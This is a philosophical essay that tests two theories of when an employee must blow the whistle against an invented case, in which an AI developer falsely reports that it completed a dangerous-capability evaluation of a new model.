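In this invented case, an AI developer tests whether its new model, working by itself, could break into the systems that control a power grid. The test has 40 tasks, with the hardest last. An evaluator runs the first 16, which the model fails, and then goes on leave. After returning, the evaluator learns from the logs that nobody ran the other 24. The draft of the company's public report on the model's safety includes the evaluator's results but says the company completed the test and found no dangerous ability.

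The company will release the model and publish the report in three weeks. The evaluator's manager refuses to change the draft, arguing that a model that fails the easy tasks would fail the hard ones too. But the previous model also failed most of the easy tasks and still completed two of the hard ones. Nine days ago the evaluator wrote to the board's safety committee, which has not answered. The evaluator has the logs and the draft, and a regulator can lawfully receive both.

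### D1 to D4

The evaluator knows that nobody finished checking the model, but does not know that it is dangerous. D1 is more plausible as a test of what a reasonable insider would believe than as a requirement that harm be certain, which the evaluator would fail. The evaluator meets the more plausible version because they can name the model, the missing tasks and the kind of accident to fear, and the previous model's results are a reason to take the danger seriously. Suppose those results support an estimate of a 2% chance of a serious accident.

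Some professions set a stricter standard. *Confidentiality and its limits*, a Minnesota State textbook chapter on professional ethics, says that professionals may break a client's confidence when major harm is clear, imminent and otherwise close to certain. A 2% chance falls far short of that. But the rule protects people who have told a doctor or lawyer their secrets, and the chapter argues that organisations have a weaker claim to secrecy than individuals do.

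The evaluator meets D2 because they explained the problem to a manager, who refused to act. It is unclear whether they meet D3, since nine days of silence could mean that the directors have rejected the warning or that nobody has opened the email. The evaluator has time to write to each director and the company's hotline, ask for an answer within a week, and still leave the regulator two weeks to act. If the evaluator does this and nobody replies, D3 is met and the Dominant Theory permits disclosure.

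D4 is harder to judge. In the wording that TU Delft reproduces, the evidence must convince an impartial observer that the employee's "view of the threat is correct". The logs prove that the report is false, but not that the model is dangerous. They are probably enough for a regulator who will investigate before acting. They would not be enough for a newspaper story saying that the model can black out a city.

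Kumar and Santoro's *A Justification of Whistleblowing* offers a useful rule against disclosing anything without adequate evidence. The evaluator can follow it by reporting that the test stopped after task 16 and letting the regulator decide what that means.

Rahul Sagar, a critic of government leaks, argues that insiders often know too little about the context of a decision to judge it. Here, for example, another team might have run the remaining 24 tasks on different computers without the evaluator knowing. Kumar and Santoro reply that Sagar's standard is too demanding, because people always have to choose with incomplete information. That is right in general, but the evaluator should still ask the manager whether anyone else finished the test.

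### D5: half a percentage point for a career

Suppose a report to the regulator would lower the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1.5%, because the regulator might persuade the company to finish the test but probably won't. Reporting would also give the evaluator a 70% chance of losing both this job and any future in the industry.

If 200 evaluators in identical situations all stay silent, there will be four accidents on average. If they all go to the regulator, the average falls to three, and 140 of the evaluators will lose their careers.

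On Davis's wording, the evaluator does not meet D5, because disclosure must *probably* prevent the harm and here it prevents only one accident in four. The Dominant Theory therefore permits the evaluator to disclose but does not require it.

The result is less clear if D5 instead weighs the harm prevented against the harm done. If each accident would kill ten people, the 200 evaluators would together save ten lives and lose 140 careers, or 14 careers for each life saved. If each accident would kill 1,000 people, they would save about seven lives for each career lost. Most people would blame someone who let seven strangers drown to keep a job. They might not blame an evaluator who passed up a 1 in 200 chance of preventing 1,000 deaths, although the average number of lives saved per career lost is the same.

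Under D5, the evaluator must decide how to weigh lost careers against lives. What counts as a reasonable cost also depends on the person. A 30-year-old with savings and skills that are useful in other industries would lose less than a 58-year-old who has only done this work.

The evaluator must also decide how far to trust the percentages. The 2% has some basis in the previous model's results, but the 1.5% is a guess about how officials and executives will behave. If disclosure would lower the risk only to 1.9%, 1,000 evaluators would have to disclose, and 700 of them would lose their careers, to prevent one accident. "All things considered" could also cover much more than the evaluator's career, including the harm a delay does to customers and the benefit of making the company's next report more honest.

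Kumar and Santoro treat the personal risk differently. They propose a "harm test" of the whistleblower's intentions, which an employee passes if they expect to lose more than they gain from disclosure. The evaluator passes easily. The likely loss of a career therefore weakens the case for a duty to disclose but helps to show that disclosure is permissible, because nobody would suspect the evaluator of seeking personal gain. Kumar and Santoro add that passing the test does not by itself justify a disclosure.

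### C1 to C6

The evaluator clearly meets C1 and C2 because they learned about the missing tasks at work and took the job freely. They also meet C3, because they believe the company is deceiving the public about a serious danger, and C4, because they believe the 16 genuine results will make the false claim more convincing.

C5 requires good grounds for those beliefs, and the timing makes it less certain that the evaluator has them. Nobody outside the company has read the draft, so it has not yet deceived anyone. The company can still withdraw it, just as someone can tear up a false insurance claim before sending it. If the wrong begins only when the company publishes the report, the evaluator has no duty under this theory until release day, when it may be too late to prevent an accident.

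Davis could reply that the company is already doing wrong by refusing to correct a statement it knows to be false. This reply is good once the directors have ignored repeated warnings. Before that, the refusal might have been one manager's misconduct, which the company would have stopped if the directors had known. The evaluator therefore probably meets C5 after the second deadline passes, but does not clearly meet it before then.

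If a director is quietly having the report rewritten, the evaluator does not meet C6, because the evaluator's work will not contribute to any deception. If nobody is correcting the report, the evaluator meets all six conditions and must disclose. Neither the 70% chance of losing a career nor the small reduction in risk changes this verdict.

### Changing one fact at a time

Each row of the table after the first changes one fact about the original case. The verdicts are based on Davis's wording of D5 and assume that the directors have ignored the second warning and that nobody is correcting the report. "No duty" and "no permission" mean only that the theory does not establish a duty or permission.

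| Case | Dominant Theory | Complicity Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | Permission but no duty, because disclosure probably won't prevent an accident (D5) | Duty |
| The report is accurate and only the risk estimate is in dispute | Permission if the danger still looks substantial; no duty (D4, D5) | No duty, because the company is deceiving nobody (C6) |
| The employee works in another team | Permission but no duty (D5) | No duty (C4) |
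| The employee has no documents | Permission but no duty (D4, D5) | Duty, if the employee's memory is reliable enough (C5) |
| The company has already released the model and the harm is over | No permission and no duty (D1) | Duty while the report still misleads people (C4) |
| The regulator has no power to act | Permission but no duty (D5) | Duty, though perhaps to tell someone else |
| The employee has left | Permission; a duty is more likely than before, but still doubtful (D5) | Duty only if C2 covers former staff |

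**An accurate report.** Suppose the report says that the company stopped the test after 16 of 40 tasks and considers the model safe anyway. The model is as dangerous as before, but the Complicity Theory no longer requires disclosure. This is reasonable if the evaluator objected only to the false statement, because readers can now judge for themselves how much the missing tasks matter. But the evaluator may think that releasing the model is reckless whatever the report says. If the release is reckless and that is a serious wrong, C3 applies to the release, and the evaluator's test results may still contribute to it.

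**Another team.** An employee who finds the logs in a shared folder has no duty under the Complicity Theory. The case is less clear if the test stopped because an engineer in another team asked for the computers. That engineer innocently helped to cut the test short but did nothing to make the report false, so the engineer's share of the responsibility seems small. An engineer who learned the truth and then refused to give the computers back would have a larger share.

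Kumar and Santoro would not permit any disclosure without documents or other evidence that can survive a fact-check. An evaluator without the logs might satisfy them by naming the file that the regulator should demand, but not by offering a vague memory of an unfinished test. The Dominant Theory is more lenient because D4 is a condition only on the duty to disclose, not on the permission.

**Harm already done.** Suppose the accident has happened and the company has withdrawn the model for good. There is no further harm to prevent, so D1 does not apply, but the false report could still mislead investigators or the victims' families. In practice, harm often continues. Minnesota State discusses Ronald Haeberle, an army photographer who recorded the killing of more than 500 Vietnamese civilians at My Lai in 1968 and kept his pictures private for over a year. Haeberle had reason to believe that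 similar killings were continuing, and earlier publication might have saved lives. If the company still tests its models in the same careless way, the evaluator can meet D1 by pointing to the next release.

**A powerless regulator.** Kumar and Santoro warn that people who report corruption through a channel they know cannot deal with it take an unreasonable risk of retaliation. They mean an internal channel, but the warning applies equally to a regulator that can only file the report. Under the Complicity Theory, the evaluator must still tell the public or a suitable representative of it, and this regulator may not be suitable.

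A California case raises a similar problem. In 1969 a therapist told the police that a patient had threatened to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The police questioned the patient and let him go, and he later murdered her. As Minnesota State recounts, a court ruled in 1974 that telling the police had not been enough and that the therapist should have warned Tarasoff. Two years later the court replaced the duty to warn with a vaguer duty to protect the public, which a call to the police might satisfy. Even the later ruling suggests that someone with a duty to protect people can't always fulfil it by telling whichever authority is easiest to reach.

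**A former employee.** In TU Delft's wording, D1 has the same flaw as C2. It refers to the organisation to which the would-be whistleblower "belongs", which leaves out former employees. The flaw is easier to fix in D1, since a former employee's warning can prevent harm as well as a current employee's. Leaving may even strengthen the duty, because an evaluator who has moved to another industry has less to lose, and D5 is then easier to satisfy if it means weighing losses against lives. On Davis's wording, though, disclosure must also be likely to prevent the accident.

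### When the theories contradict each other

In the original case, one theory implies a duty to blow the whistle and the other does not. Whether the theories contradict each other depends on the purpose of the conditions.

Suppose a school gives a free bus pass to every pupil who lives more than three miles away, and also to every pupil from a poor family. These two rules can't conflict. The first rule doesn't give a pass to a poor pupil who lives next door, but it doesn't forbid one either. If the first rule instead gave passes only to pupils who live more than three miles away, the two rules would contradict each other.

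The same is true of the two theories. If both sets of conditions are merely sufficient, they amount to two claims:

1. An employee who meets D1 to D5 has a duty to disclose.
2. An employee who meets C1 to C6 has a duty to disclose.

Neither claim implies that someone has no duty, so the two cannot contradict each other. The evaluator fails D5, but the Dominant Theory leaves open whether the evaluator has a duty on other grounds.

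The contradiction appears if D5 is also necessary. The evaluator then has no duty because disclosure will probably fail, and has a duty because the evaluator meets C1 to C6. A contradiction can also arise for an employee in another team who could certainly prevent the accident at no personal risk. The Dominant Theory would give this employee a duty, but if C4 is necessary, the employee has none.

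Some contradictions matter more than others to a person deciding what to do. In the original case, the evaluator can satisfy both theories by disclosing, because one requires it and the other at least permits it. The contradiction is more serious in the case where the harm is already over, if D1 is necessary for permission, because the Complicity Theory would then require a disclosure that the Dominant Theory forbids.

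A defender of the Dominant Theory can avoid this result by treating D1 to D3 as sufficient but not necessary for permission, while keeping D4 and D5 as necessary for a duty. This defense is unavailable if permission and duty have the same necessary conditions. Bouville quotes an engineering textbook by Martin and Schinzinger that lists conditions for permissible whistleblowing and adds that under them "there is also an obligation". If D1 to D5 were likewise conditions for both permission and duty, and all were necessary, the evaluator would have neither, and the two theories would conflict even in the original case.

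### What it costs to combine them

Under the simplest combination, an employee must disclose if they meet *either* D1 to D5 *or* C1 to C6. This covers both the evaluator and the employee in another team who could easily prevent the accident. But like the Complicity Theory, it sets no limit on what an employee must sacrifice, so the evaluator must give up a career for a 1 in 200 chance of preventing an accident. It also explains the duty in two ways instead of one, which is a drawback only if whistleblowers' duties have a single source.

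Requiring both sets of conditions would protect employees from excessive demands, but it would excuse almost everyone. An employee on another team who had perfect evidence would have no duty because of C4, and the evaluator would have none because of D5.

The Ethics Centre, an Australian ethics organisation, joins the two ideas by suggesting that keeping quiet about a company's harmful service might breach "a natural duty to not cause harm to others". This would turn the Dominant Theory's concern with harm into a duty not to do wrong, which is stronger. The suggestion is plausible for the evaluator, whose results make a dangerous release look safe, but much less plausible for an employee in another team, who fails to prevent the harm but does not cause it.

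Minnesota State's chapter combines the theories differently. It holds that a professional whose work contributes to harm must first object inside the organisation, then tell the public if that fails. The duty comes from complicity, but the order of steps resembles D2 and D3. However, the chapter bases this duty on a profession's promise to serve the public. It suggests that Haeberle may have had no duty to publish his photographs because his rank did not make him a professional. AI evaluators have no licence to practise, so it is unclear whether the argument covers them, though the public relies on their results much as it relies on an engineer's.

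A more promising combination keeps D1 to D5 but lets the "reasonable cost" in D5 increase with the employee's contribution to the wrong. For the same small reduction in risk, an employee in another team might have to put up with an unpleasant month at work, while the evaluator might have to risk their career. D5 would also have to be changed so that the chance of success is weighed together with the size of the harm, because neither employee has a duty under Davis's wording.

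The drawback of this combination is that the duty depends on results again. If neither the regulator nor any other recipient could prevent the accident, the evaluator has no duty, because even a small sacrifice would achieve nothing. Davis would say that the readers of the false report are still owed the truth. Anyone who agrees with him needs a separate duty to correct a deception that one's own work supports, and has to say how much an employee must give up to fulfil it when the correction will not make anyone safer.
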